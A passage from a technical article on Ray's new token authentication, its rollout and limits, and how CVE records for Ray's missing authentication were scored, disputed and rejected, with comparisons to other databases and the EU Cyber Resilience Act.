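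The fifth row is unusual because a server that doesn't require a token could ignore one. Ray instead refuses it, which prevents a user from sending a token and wrongly concluding that the cluster checks it. This removes one way for a login to become the "facade of security" that Anyscale feared in 2023.

Built-in authentication also creates work for some operators who secure Ray with a login proxy. Many of these proxies add their own Authorization header to the requests they forward. If Ray's authentication is off, the dashboard rejects those requests, so the operator has to either configure the proxy to remove the header or turn on Ray's token authentication.

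### The rollout

| Version | Release | Token authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | November 26, 2025 | Available, off by default |
| 2.55.0 | Mid-April 2026 | Can use Kubernetes permissions, still off by default |
| 2.59 | Probably between August 19 and November 16, 2026 | On by default for local clusters |
| 2.61 | Not out by November 29, 2026 | On by default for every cluster |

The date for 2.59 is an inference. On August 19, Saglam still described the token as something users had to turn on, but by November 16 Ray's published guide described the new default for local clusters. On November 29, the newest release on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, was 2.60.1, so the default for every cluster existed only in Ray's development version.

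Anyscale's launch announcement was confusing about whether token authentication was on by default. Saglam wrote in November 2025 that the token would "ship as an opt-out to ease migration" and become the default later. An opt-out feature is on until the user turns it off, so Saglam presumably meant opt-in. The announcement also said that every server component "now enforces authentication". An operator who read only that could have upgraded and believed the cluster was protected.

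The default in Ray 2.59 helps most on laptops, where the browser attack was the main danger. It does less for cloud clusters because a newly rented machine usually has no token file. Without one, the command that starts a head node logs a warning and starts Ray without authentication. The clusters that attackers took over in the ShadowRay campaigns could therefore have been just as open on 2.59.

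This halfway stage can also break a cluster. The machine that serves as the head node may already have a token file if someone once ran a local Ray program on it. Ray will find the file and require the token. Worker nodes don't turn authentication on by themselves, so they can't join, even if they run on the same machine. The proper fix is to turn authentication on for the workers, but an operator in a hurry may turn it off on the head node instead.

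Version 2.61 treats all nodes alike and won't start a head node that has no token. An operator can still turn authentication off, but has to do so on every node and every user's computer. That makes an open cluster a deliberate choice, although a colleague who later copies the configuration may not know that anyone made that choice.

Managed services don't have to wait for Ray 2.61. According to Ray's guide, users of hosted versions should ask their provider about authentication, which Anyscale handles automatically for its users.

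### Job submission and DNS rebinding

A cluster that requires a token would refuse the test jobs that the ShadowRay attackers sent out to find victims.

Guessing the token is hopeless if a computer chose it at random. For older versions of KubeRay, Ray's instructions have the operator generate a token from 32 random bytes, or 256 bits, which allows

2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷

different tokens. An attacker who tried a billion a second for a century would get through about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them, and would have roughly a 3 × 10⁻⁵⁹ chance of finding the right one.

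A token that a person chooses may be far weaker. Since version 1.6, KubeRay has let operators supply their own tokens, and the example in its release notes is "super-secret-example-token". An operator who copies it unchanged will have a secret that anyone can look up, much like the default database password that Ray clusters once seemed to share.

DNS rebinding fails because the malicious page can't obtain the token. The developer's browser may have the token in a cookie saved for localhost, but browsers match cookies to domain names. It won't send the cookie to the attacker's domain, even after the attacker points that domain at the developer's machine.

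### Eavesdropping and stolen tokens

A token stops casual attackers who find port 8265 open to the internet, but Ray sends the token with every request and doesn't encrypt it. If an engineer opens the dashboard over plain HTTP, anyone who can watch the traffic can copy the token from a single request and submit jobs. Ray's guide therefore warns against putting a cluster on the internet without encryption, even if it requires a token, and recommends port forwarding, a proxy that adds TLS, or a virtual private network.

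An attacker can steal the token without watching the network. A cluster with 20 machines and 10 users has about 30 copies of it, usually in plain text. One of the users might leave a laptop unlocked or accidentally publish the token with some code. The token never expires, so a copy from an old backup works until the cluster switches to a new one.

A token stolen from a public code repository gives a stranger full control of an exposed cluster, but it is of little use if a firewall blocks the connection. This is a good reason to keep the cluster on a private network after turning on token authentication.

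A token does not stop a malicious package inside a legitimate user's job, and the package's code can probably steal the token. Ray's guide recommends keeping the token in a file instead of an environment variable, because other code can read environment variables. Yet KubeRay puts the token in an environment variable in every Ray container. A file offers only a little more protection, since jobs normally run under the same account as Ray and can read that account's files. The attacker could use a stolen token to submit new jobs after the team has found and removed the bad package, so the team should replace the token too.

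Another gap is that versions before 2.52.0 have no token check, and changing the default in a new release doesn't protect clusters that nobody upgrades. The study of Ollama servers by Xu and colleagues suggests that few operators will upgrade. Old versions can also remain in use on managed services. Anyscale provides major security fixes for about six months after a release. Workloads on unsupported versions may continue to run, although their clusters are still behind Anyscale's login.

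### One secret for a whole team

Because everyone uses the same token, Ray can't identify who sent a request. Suppose ten engineers share a cluster and someone submits a job that deletes a trained model. The sender could be any of the ten or someone who stole the token, and the team would need other evidence, such as the address the request came from, to find out who it was.

Removing one person's access is also awkward. When an engineer leaves, the operator has to stop the cluster, restart it with a new token and give that token to the other nine. This is disruptive during a long training run, so a team may put it off and leave a former colleague with a working token.

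Ray 2.55 introduced an alternative for clusters on Kubernetes. Ray's developers released it in mid-April 2026, and it also works with outside accounts, such as Google's, if the operator has connected them to Kubernetes. Ray's guide to Kubernetes access control describes a check with these steps:

1. The user sends a personal Kubernetes credential in place of the shared token.
2. Ray asks Kubernetes whose credential it is.
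3. Ray asks Kubernetes whether that person has a permission called "ray:write" for this particular cluster.
4. If so, Ray accepts the request and remembers the credential for up to five minutes.

An administrator can now revoke one engineer's access by deleting that engineer's permission, without issuing new tokens to anyone else or stopping the cluster. The engineer may keep access for another five minutes because Ray caches credentials it has already checked.

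This is an improvement, but it is incomplete. The guide describes only the one permission, so it offers no way to let a manager watch a training run without also letting them submit jobs. According to KubeRay's release notes for version 1.6, this mode doesn't support two of KubeRay's standard ways of running Ray, one for individual jobs and one for serving models. Teams that don't use Kubernetes have only the shared token.

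Built-in authentication also weakens isolation. Ray's pods need their own Kubernetes credential to check users, and KubeRay puts it inside the containers, where a malicious job could read it. Bernsen and Thomas had advised operators not to give Ray's pods such a credential. An operator has to decide whether knowing who submitted each job is worth the risk, and can reduce that risk by giving the pods as few Kubernetes permissions as possible.

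### How other software changed its defaults

The databases Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch went through similar changes. Like Ray, they were easy to start without a password, and many operators left them open to the internet. In early 2017, attackers deleted the contents of tens of thousands of exposed MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms.

| Software | Version and year | New default |
|---|---|---|
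| Redis | 3.2, 2016 | Refuses other machines if the operator has set neither a password nor an address |
| MongoDB | 3.6, 2017 | Listens only on localhost in all official packages |
| Elasticsearch | 8.0, 2022 | Creates a password and certificates at first start, then requires a login and encrypts traffic |
| Ray | 2.61, announced | Requires a shared token, without encryption |

Redis and MongoDB limited who could connect but did not require everyone to log in. If an operator configures MongoDB to listen on every address, it accepts connections without a password unless the operator also turns on authentication. Ray's dashboard already limited connections in 2023 by binding to localhost by default.

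Elasticsearch is the better comparison for Ray 2.61, since both require a credential even after the operator opens the service to other machines. Elasticsearch also encrypts the connection and lets an operator create separate users. Ray's developers leave encryption to the operator, so a stranger on the same network may be able to capture Ray's token but not an Elasticsearch password.

Systems that start with a shared secret may later add individual users with separate permissions, as Redis did in version 6, in 2020. In Amazon's hosted version of Redis, role-based access has replaced the shared password, and Amazon requires it for caches whose servers it manages, according to AWS's *Authenticating with the Valkey and Redis OSS AUTH command*. Ray's option to use Kubernetes permissions is a step in the same direction, though the shared token is still its normal method.

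A developer can also change a default without breaking existing installations. Iroh, a company that helps devices connect over the internet, runs relays, which are servers that pass on traffic when two devices can't connect directly. Relays deployed from June 2026 onward require authentication, while older ones stay open until their owners change a setting (McKelvey, 2026, *Protect your relays*). This avoids interruptions but leaves the older relays exposed.

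Ray 2.61 does the reverse, so a cluster that worked without a token stops working after the upgrade until the operator distributes a token or turns authentication off. This is more disruptive, but it forces operators who upgrade to decide whether to use authentication. Many of Ray's oldest clusters may never be upgraded, though.

### Whether a login makes operators careless

Anyscale had feared that operators would neglect their firewalls if Ray had a login. The study by Hou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much neglect would cancel the benefit. Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a browser, creates a token by default, while Ollama has no login of its own. In the researchers' samples, 14.0% of Jupyter services responded without a login, compared with 80.5% of Ollama services. If Jupyter without a token would have been as open as Ollama, the token would have had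 to make operators expose

80.5 / 14.0 ≈ 5.8

times as many notebooks before it did more harm than good.

This comparison only weakly supports the critics. People use the two programs for different purposes, and the thousands of Jupyter services in the study show that many operators will put a program with a token on the open internet. Some may have done so because they trusted the token, as Anyscale feared. Others would have done so anyway, and a count from a single date can't separate the two groups.

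A better test would count exposed services before and after a change of default and compare both counts with the total number of installations. Nobody can do this yet for Ray's remote clusters, because the version that changes their default had not been released by late November 2026. The period since November 2025 wouldn't be a fair test, because token authentication has been off by default on most clusters.

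Version 2.61 should make the question easier to study, because researchers won't have to submit jobs to other people's clusters. A cluster that requires a token will return error 401 even for a harmless request to list its jobs, so a scanner could count protected and unprotected clusters separately.

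## How disclosure and the CVE system handle disputed flaws

Many operators learn about flaws from scanners, which compare the software on a machine with databases of known vulnerabilities. Those databases get much of their information from CVE records. This has worked badly for Ray's missing authentication, partly because Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability and partly because the records contained ordinary mistakes.

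### From a private report to a public record

Coordinated disclosure usually has five stages. The dates below are those for CVE-2023-48022, the missing authentication.

1. A researcher reports the flaw to the developer in private. Bishop Fox notified Anyscale on August 28, 2023.
2. The developer decides whether the report is valid and, if so, prepares a patch. Bishop Fox allowed 90 days, which ended on November 26 without a patch.
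3. An authorized organization reserves a CVE identifier. MITRE reserved this one on November 13.
4. The researcher, the developer or both publish an advisory, and the CVE record appears at about the same time. MITRE published this record on November 28.
5. Other databases copy the record and add details such as a severity score, and scanners start to look for the flaw.

A deadline keeps a developer from putting off a fix forever, but it can mean that attackers learn of a flaw before a patch exists. Without a deadline, disclosure can be very slow. Ha's report of Ray's request-forgery flaw stayed private for 16 months, and Protect AI published it only near the end of Bishop Fox's 90-day disclosure period. Secrecy was already doing little to protect operators from the missing authentication, since the first known sign of an attack came eight days after Bishop Fox contacted Anyscale.

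### Who may assign an identifier

Only CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may assign CVE identifiers. There are nearly 500 CNAs, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), including software companies, open-source projects, bug-bounty programs and government response centers. Each has a defined scope, such as one company's products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, often the developer, the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root finds that a vulnerability exists, it directs another CNA to assign the identifier. A developer therefore can't keep a flaw out of the CVE system just by refusing to assign it an identifier.

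MITRE also acts as a CNA of last resort. If a developer is unwilling to request an identifier or can't be reached, MITRE will accept a researcher's request as long as the claim appears valid under the rules. MITRE assigned CVE-2023-48022 itself.

Anyone may dispute a CVE record. Under the CVE Program's policy (2022), a dispute starts with the responsible CNA and can move up to its Root and then to a Top-Level Root, such as MITRE. A second version of the policy took effect in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. If the two sides still disagree, the record can stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, or the CNA can reject it.

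Few published CVE records are tagged as disputed or later rejected. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Program's board, counted the records for runZero in January 2026 and found 40,480 with 2025 numbers. Of these, 120 had a disputed tag. CNAs had rejected 1,648, but 1,545 of those had never been published, often because someone noticed a duplicate. The other 103 were public before their CNAs rejected them, and 18 of those had first had a disputed tag. Most disputed records therefore stay in place. Rejection was more common among disputed records with 2024 numbers, of which CNAs rejected 82 and left 105 in place with the tag.

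### The rules on insecure defaults

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers both weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions that let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Ray's missing authentication easily fits the first category. Whether it fits the second depends on whose policy counts, because Anyscale's policy was to trust everyone who could reach the cluster.

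If a developer agrees that a vulnerability exists, CNAs should normally accept that. Ray's developers accepted the report of CVE-2025-62593, the browser attack, and fixed the flaw, so there was no dispute. Disputes arise mainly when the developer intended the behavior.

The rules for such cases have changed. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules*, in the version that took effect in May 2025, dealt with insecure default settings in one sentence, which told CNAs to treat them as vulnerabilities. The version in force since August 25, 2026 keeps this as the general rule but warns that the decision can be complicated and is more likely than others to cause disputes. It also adds more detailed guidance:

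- CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, or if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented.
- They may decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is widely known and consistently well documented.
- They should accept the developer's judgment if the developer calls a default a vulnerability or changes the default to fix one.

"Should" marks a recommendation in these rules, so a CNA can depart from it without breaking them. The new version does not apply to existing records.

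### CVE-2023-48022 in the databases

The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which is tagged as disputed, describes an attacker running code through the Jobs API and then gives the vendor's position that Ray belongs only in a strictly controlled network. Telling readers about both the danger and the disagreement is good in principle, but much of the useful information was missing or wrong.

Oligo Security reported in 2024 that Google's OSV database had no entry for the flaw and that most static scanners, which examine software without running it, missed it. Oligo blamed the "disputed" tag, but there were probably other causes too. MITRE's part of the record lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a", which gives a scanner nothing to match. CISA later added the product's name and two version numbers.

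According to OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), GitHub published an advisory on the same day as MITRE but did not finish reviewing it until September 30, 2025, 22 months later. OSV takes advisories from GitHub's reviewed collection, so this delay may help explain the gap. OSV now also has the CVE record, marked as disputed.

The record also lists the wrong type of flaw. CISA and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) both label it as server-side request forgery, which describes the log-proxy flaw, CVE-2023-48023. Bishop Fox's original advisory had swapped the two flaws' identifiers, a mistake it corrected on December 4, 2023. NVD's analysts probably took the label from the uncorrected advisory. CISA's label appears to date from 2024, so it may have been copied from NVD. The written description was right, but software that sorts vulnerabilities usually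 uses the label. A team that relied on the label might have blocked Ray's access to the cloud's metadata service and left the Jobs API open.

CISA's assessment of the threat was also out of date. On March 29, 2024, the agency recorded that public demonstration code existed, which is a lower category than active exploitation, although Oligo had reported real attacks three days earlier.

### Why two version numbers mislead

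The record lists Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the versions in Bishop Fox's advisory, so OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists only those two as affected. A scanner that follows the list literally will flag 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, but not 2.7.0 or anything after 2.8.0.

No version before 2.52.0 could require a token for the Jobs API. OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) lists 44 finished Ray releases after 2.8.0 and before 2.52.0. All of them had the same open Jobs API, but none is on the list for CVE-2023-48022.

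An operator who gets a critical alert for Ray 2.8.0 can clear it by upgrading to 2.8.1, which left the Jobs API open. This is worse than having no alert, because the operator now has a reason to think the problem is solved.

Extending the list of affected versions to everything before 2.52.0 would help, but it would still be incomplete. Clusters on later versions are also open if nobody has turned on token authentication, while an older cluster may be safe behind a login proxy. Because the danger depends on settings and firewalls, a scanner has to check the cluster's configuration or try to connect to it, rather than rely on the version number.

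GitHub and GitLab have partly avoided the problem by leaving version numbers out of their descriptions. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) describes Ray as allowing remote attackers to run code through the Jobs API.

### How one assumption changes the score

NVD gives the flaw a CVSS 3.1 severity score of 9.8. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which reproduces NVD's data, breaks this into 5.9 for impact and 3.9 for ease of exploitation.

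The impact part depends on the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. NVD rates all three as high, which CVSS represents by the number 0.56:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87.

The other part multiplies four numbers. They represent an attack over a network (0.85), with little difficulty (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without help from a user (0.85):

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

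The sum is 9.76, and CVSS always rounds up, so the score is 9.8.

If the attacker first has to be on the cluster's private network, the access counts as adjacent under CVSS, and 0.62 replaces the first 0.85. Exploitability falls to 2.84, the sum is 8.71, and the score is 8.8. The score is still high because an attacker who gets in can do just as much damage.

Anyscale argued in 2023 that running a command gives a trusted user no new abilities. By that reasoning, the flaw has no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and CVSS gives any flaw with no impact a score of zero.

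| Who can reach the Jobs API | What changes in the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet | Nothing | 9.8 |
| Anyone on the private network | Adjacent access instead of network access | 8.8 |
| Only people already allowed to run commands | No impact | 0 |

The two sides can therefore agree on how CVSS calculates a score and still disagree about the result, because they disagree about one of the inputs, who can reach a cluster. Scorers usually assume a reasonable worst case, and since attackers have found Ray clusters open to the internet, 9.8 is a fair published score. CVSS also lets operators recalculate the score for their own network, so a company with a well-guarded cluster can justify a lower one.

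### CVE-2025-34351

Ray 2.52.0 introduced an optional token on November 26, 2025. The same day, VulnCheck published a second record about the decision to leave the token off by default. That record lasted less than a week.

According to NVD's change history, VulnCheck replaced the description of CVE-2025-34351 on December 2 with a notice that it had rejected the record at the request of MITRE, acting as the Top-Level Root. The reason given was that the record "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". On December 9, VulnCheck added that the record conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-34351 (GCVE-0-2025-34351)* (2025) lists the older record as the replacement.

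Other databases kept listing the flaw after the rejection. GitHub's reviewers had approved an advisory for it the day before, on December 1. OSV's copy of that advisory, last changed in February 2026, still rated the flaw as critical and listed every version of Ray up to 2.52.0 as affected. GitLab still had an entry in May 2026 stating that no solution was available, even though an operator could turn the token on.

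These leftover entries were in some ways more useful than the official record. An operator running Ray 2.30 would get a warning from the rejected record but not from the surviving one, which lists only two versions. But the leftover entries stop at 2.52.0, even though the token stayed off by default for multi-machine clusters in later releases.

### Was the rejection right?

The best argument for rejecting the record is that it was a duplicate. An attacker would use the same Jobs API in the same way to do the same damage, and two identifiers for one problem make extra work for everyone who tracks them. The rules allow a CNA either to treat what an incomplete fix leaves insecure as a new vulnerability or to keep using the old identifier.

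MITRE could also point out that Ray 2.52.0 was no less secure than the version before it, since adding an optional token removed no protection. If adding one leads to a new critical CVE record, developers may hesitate to release a security feature until they are ready to make it mandatory.

Another rule that helps Anyscale says CNAs should not treat a well-documented change to a default setting as a vulnerability if an authorized user made the change. An operator who moves Ray's dashboard off localhost makes such a change. However, Ray's own documentation calls that step mandatory in Docker, which weakens this argument.

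VulnCheck's first reason, that there was no valid vulnerability, is harder to defend. Under the rules in force that December, CNAs were supposed to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, with no exception for a vendor's security model. A CNA that could not reach a clear decision was supposed to assign an identifier so that people would have a way to discuss the problem. Anyscale itself recommended turning the token on and planned to make it the default, which suggests it no longer considered the open setting good enough.

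The two reasons are also hard to reconcile, because if the token's default setting was not a vulnerability, it is odd to replace its record with another about the same open Jobs API. MITRE has left CVE-2023-48022 public with a disputed tag for three years and could have asked VulnCheck to use the same tag. Huntr's rejection of its PyTorch record raised a similar problem, because there too, whether the behavior counted as a flaw depended on the developers' view of whom to trust.

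It was therefore reasonable to merge the two records but not to call the second one invalid. The merger should also have moved the useful information into the surviving record. On December 17 MITRE added a sentence to CVE-2023-48022 explaining that users of version 2.52.0 and later can choose token authentication. It did not change the two version numbers, so scanners still had no basis for warning those users.

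It is unclear whether the newer rules would have changed the result. With the token off, a stranger can directly exploit any cluster they can reach, which supports assigning a record. Ray's security page has long described the risk, which weakens that case, but Oligo found that some industry experts did not know about the Jobs API, so it is hard to call the default widely known. Ray's developers have since started turning the token on by default. CNAs should now accept such a change as evidence of a vulnerability if the developer made it to fix one, but Anyscale could answer that it was only adding another layer of protection.

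The CVE Board (2026) discussed another dispute without naming the software. The vendor's CNA did not at first regard the report as a vulnerability, but the CNA that had brought the dispute eventually published a record, whereas Ray's was rejected. Board members broadly agreed that clearer written reasons for such decisions would prevent misunderstandings. They also complained that the organizations involved settle disputes through long email threads that make cases hard to follow. The public explanation for rejecting Ray's record was two sentences long, so outsiders can't tell how MITRE weighed the rule on insecure defaults.

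### A probable duplicate from 2026

VulnCheck filed another questionable record, CVE-2026-32981, on March 17, 2026. According to NVD, it covers a flaw in how Ray's dashboard serves static files, which lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder in versions before 2.8.1. CVE-2023-6020 already covered a flaw in the same part of the dashboard that had the same effect and was fixed in the same release.

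The 2026 record is very probably a duplicate, because nothing in its description distinguishes the flaw from the old one, though Ray 2.8.1 may have fixed two separate mistakes in that code. The new record cites demonstration code on Packet Storm, and VulnCheck may have created the record because of that demonstration without noticing the earlier one.

The CVE number is misleading because it makes a flaw that became public in 2023 look new. Anyone counting Ray's vulnerabilities by year would include this one in 2026, although Ray's developers had fixed the mistake more than two years earlier. The rules allow a CNA to use the year in which it reserved the identifier. A duplicate also creates work for other companies. By July 2026, Red Hat had attached a list to the record showing which of its AI products were affected and which builds were not.

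### What maintainers have to prepare for

Attackers can now start looking for a flaw within hours of its disclosure. In May 2026 the developers of PraisonAI, an open-source framework for coordinating AI agents, announced that one of its servers had authentication turned off by default. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a scanner was searching the internet for the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes later. The security company Sysdig saw the scanner confirm that it could get in without a token, but did not see it start any agents. This was a search for victims rather than a full attack, but an attacker could have followed up at once.

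PraisonAI's flaw closely resembles Ray's, since both servers accepted instructions from anyone who could connect. PraisonAI's developers called it a vulnerability, listed the affected versions and released a fix, so scanners could give users correct advice. The flaw's severity score was 7.3, below Ray's 9.8, probably because a stranger could only start tasks that the operator had already set up.

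Few operators can install a patch within four hours, especially if the announcement comes at night. Developers can help by publishing the patch, the advisory and an accurate list of affected versions together. Requiring a login by default also gives operators more time to patch.

AI tools add to the pressure, because they let many more people search the same code for flaws. Suppose that each searcher has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw within 90 days, and that they work independently. With five searchers, the chance that at least one finds it is

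1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

If each of 100 people searching independently had a 2% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one would find it is about 87%. As searching gets easier, it becomes harder to keep a flaw secret for 90 days, so maintainers may have to fix serious flaws much sooner than the deadline requires.

More searching also produces more reports, and some will be worthless. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability* (2026) lists AI-generated noise as a source of tension over disputed records. Maintainers can't ignore AI-generated reports, since AI tools also find real flaws, and a bad report may take as long to check as a good one. A written security policy saves some of this time. PyTorch's maintainers, for example, can answer many reports about its distributed features by pointing to a paragraph in the project's policy.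 But a maintainer can also use that paragraph to dismiss a report that deserves attention, such as one about an attacker who gets in through a browser.

In July 2026 CISA and four partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It recommends that suppliers publish a disclosure policy and decide in advance how they will assess reports, fix flaws and assign CVE identifiers. For a framework like Ray, the policy would also need to explain whom the developers expect an operator to trust, so that researchers know before reporting a flaw whether the developers are likely to dispute it.

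Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The requirement also covers products that were already on the market.

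The Act generally excludes free software that isn't supplied commercially and places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects. A volunteer who contributes to Ray therefore doesn't have to file reports, but a company that sells a product containing Ray may have to, even though it didn't write the vulnerable code. Hosted services can fall under different EU rules.

A "disputed" tag would probably not excuse a manufacturer from reporting. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the duty to report begins when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. A company could still argue that an open Jobs API is a feature and that the operator's firewall was the weakness. No court has ruled on that argument for software like Ray.

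That argument will become harder to make on December 11, 2027, when most of the Act's other requirements take effect. Manufacturers will then have to ship products with secure default settings and, where their risk assessment calls for it, protect them from unauthorized access with measures such as authentication. Buyers and manufacturers can agree on different defaults only for products made to order for a business. A company selling a Ray-based product in the EU would have a legal reason to turn on Ray's token authentication, whatever happens to the CVE record.
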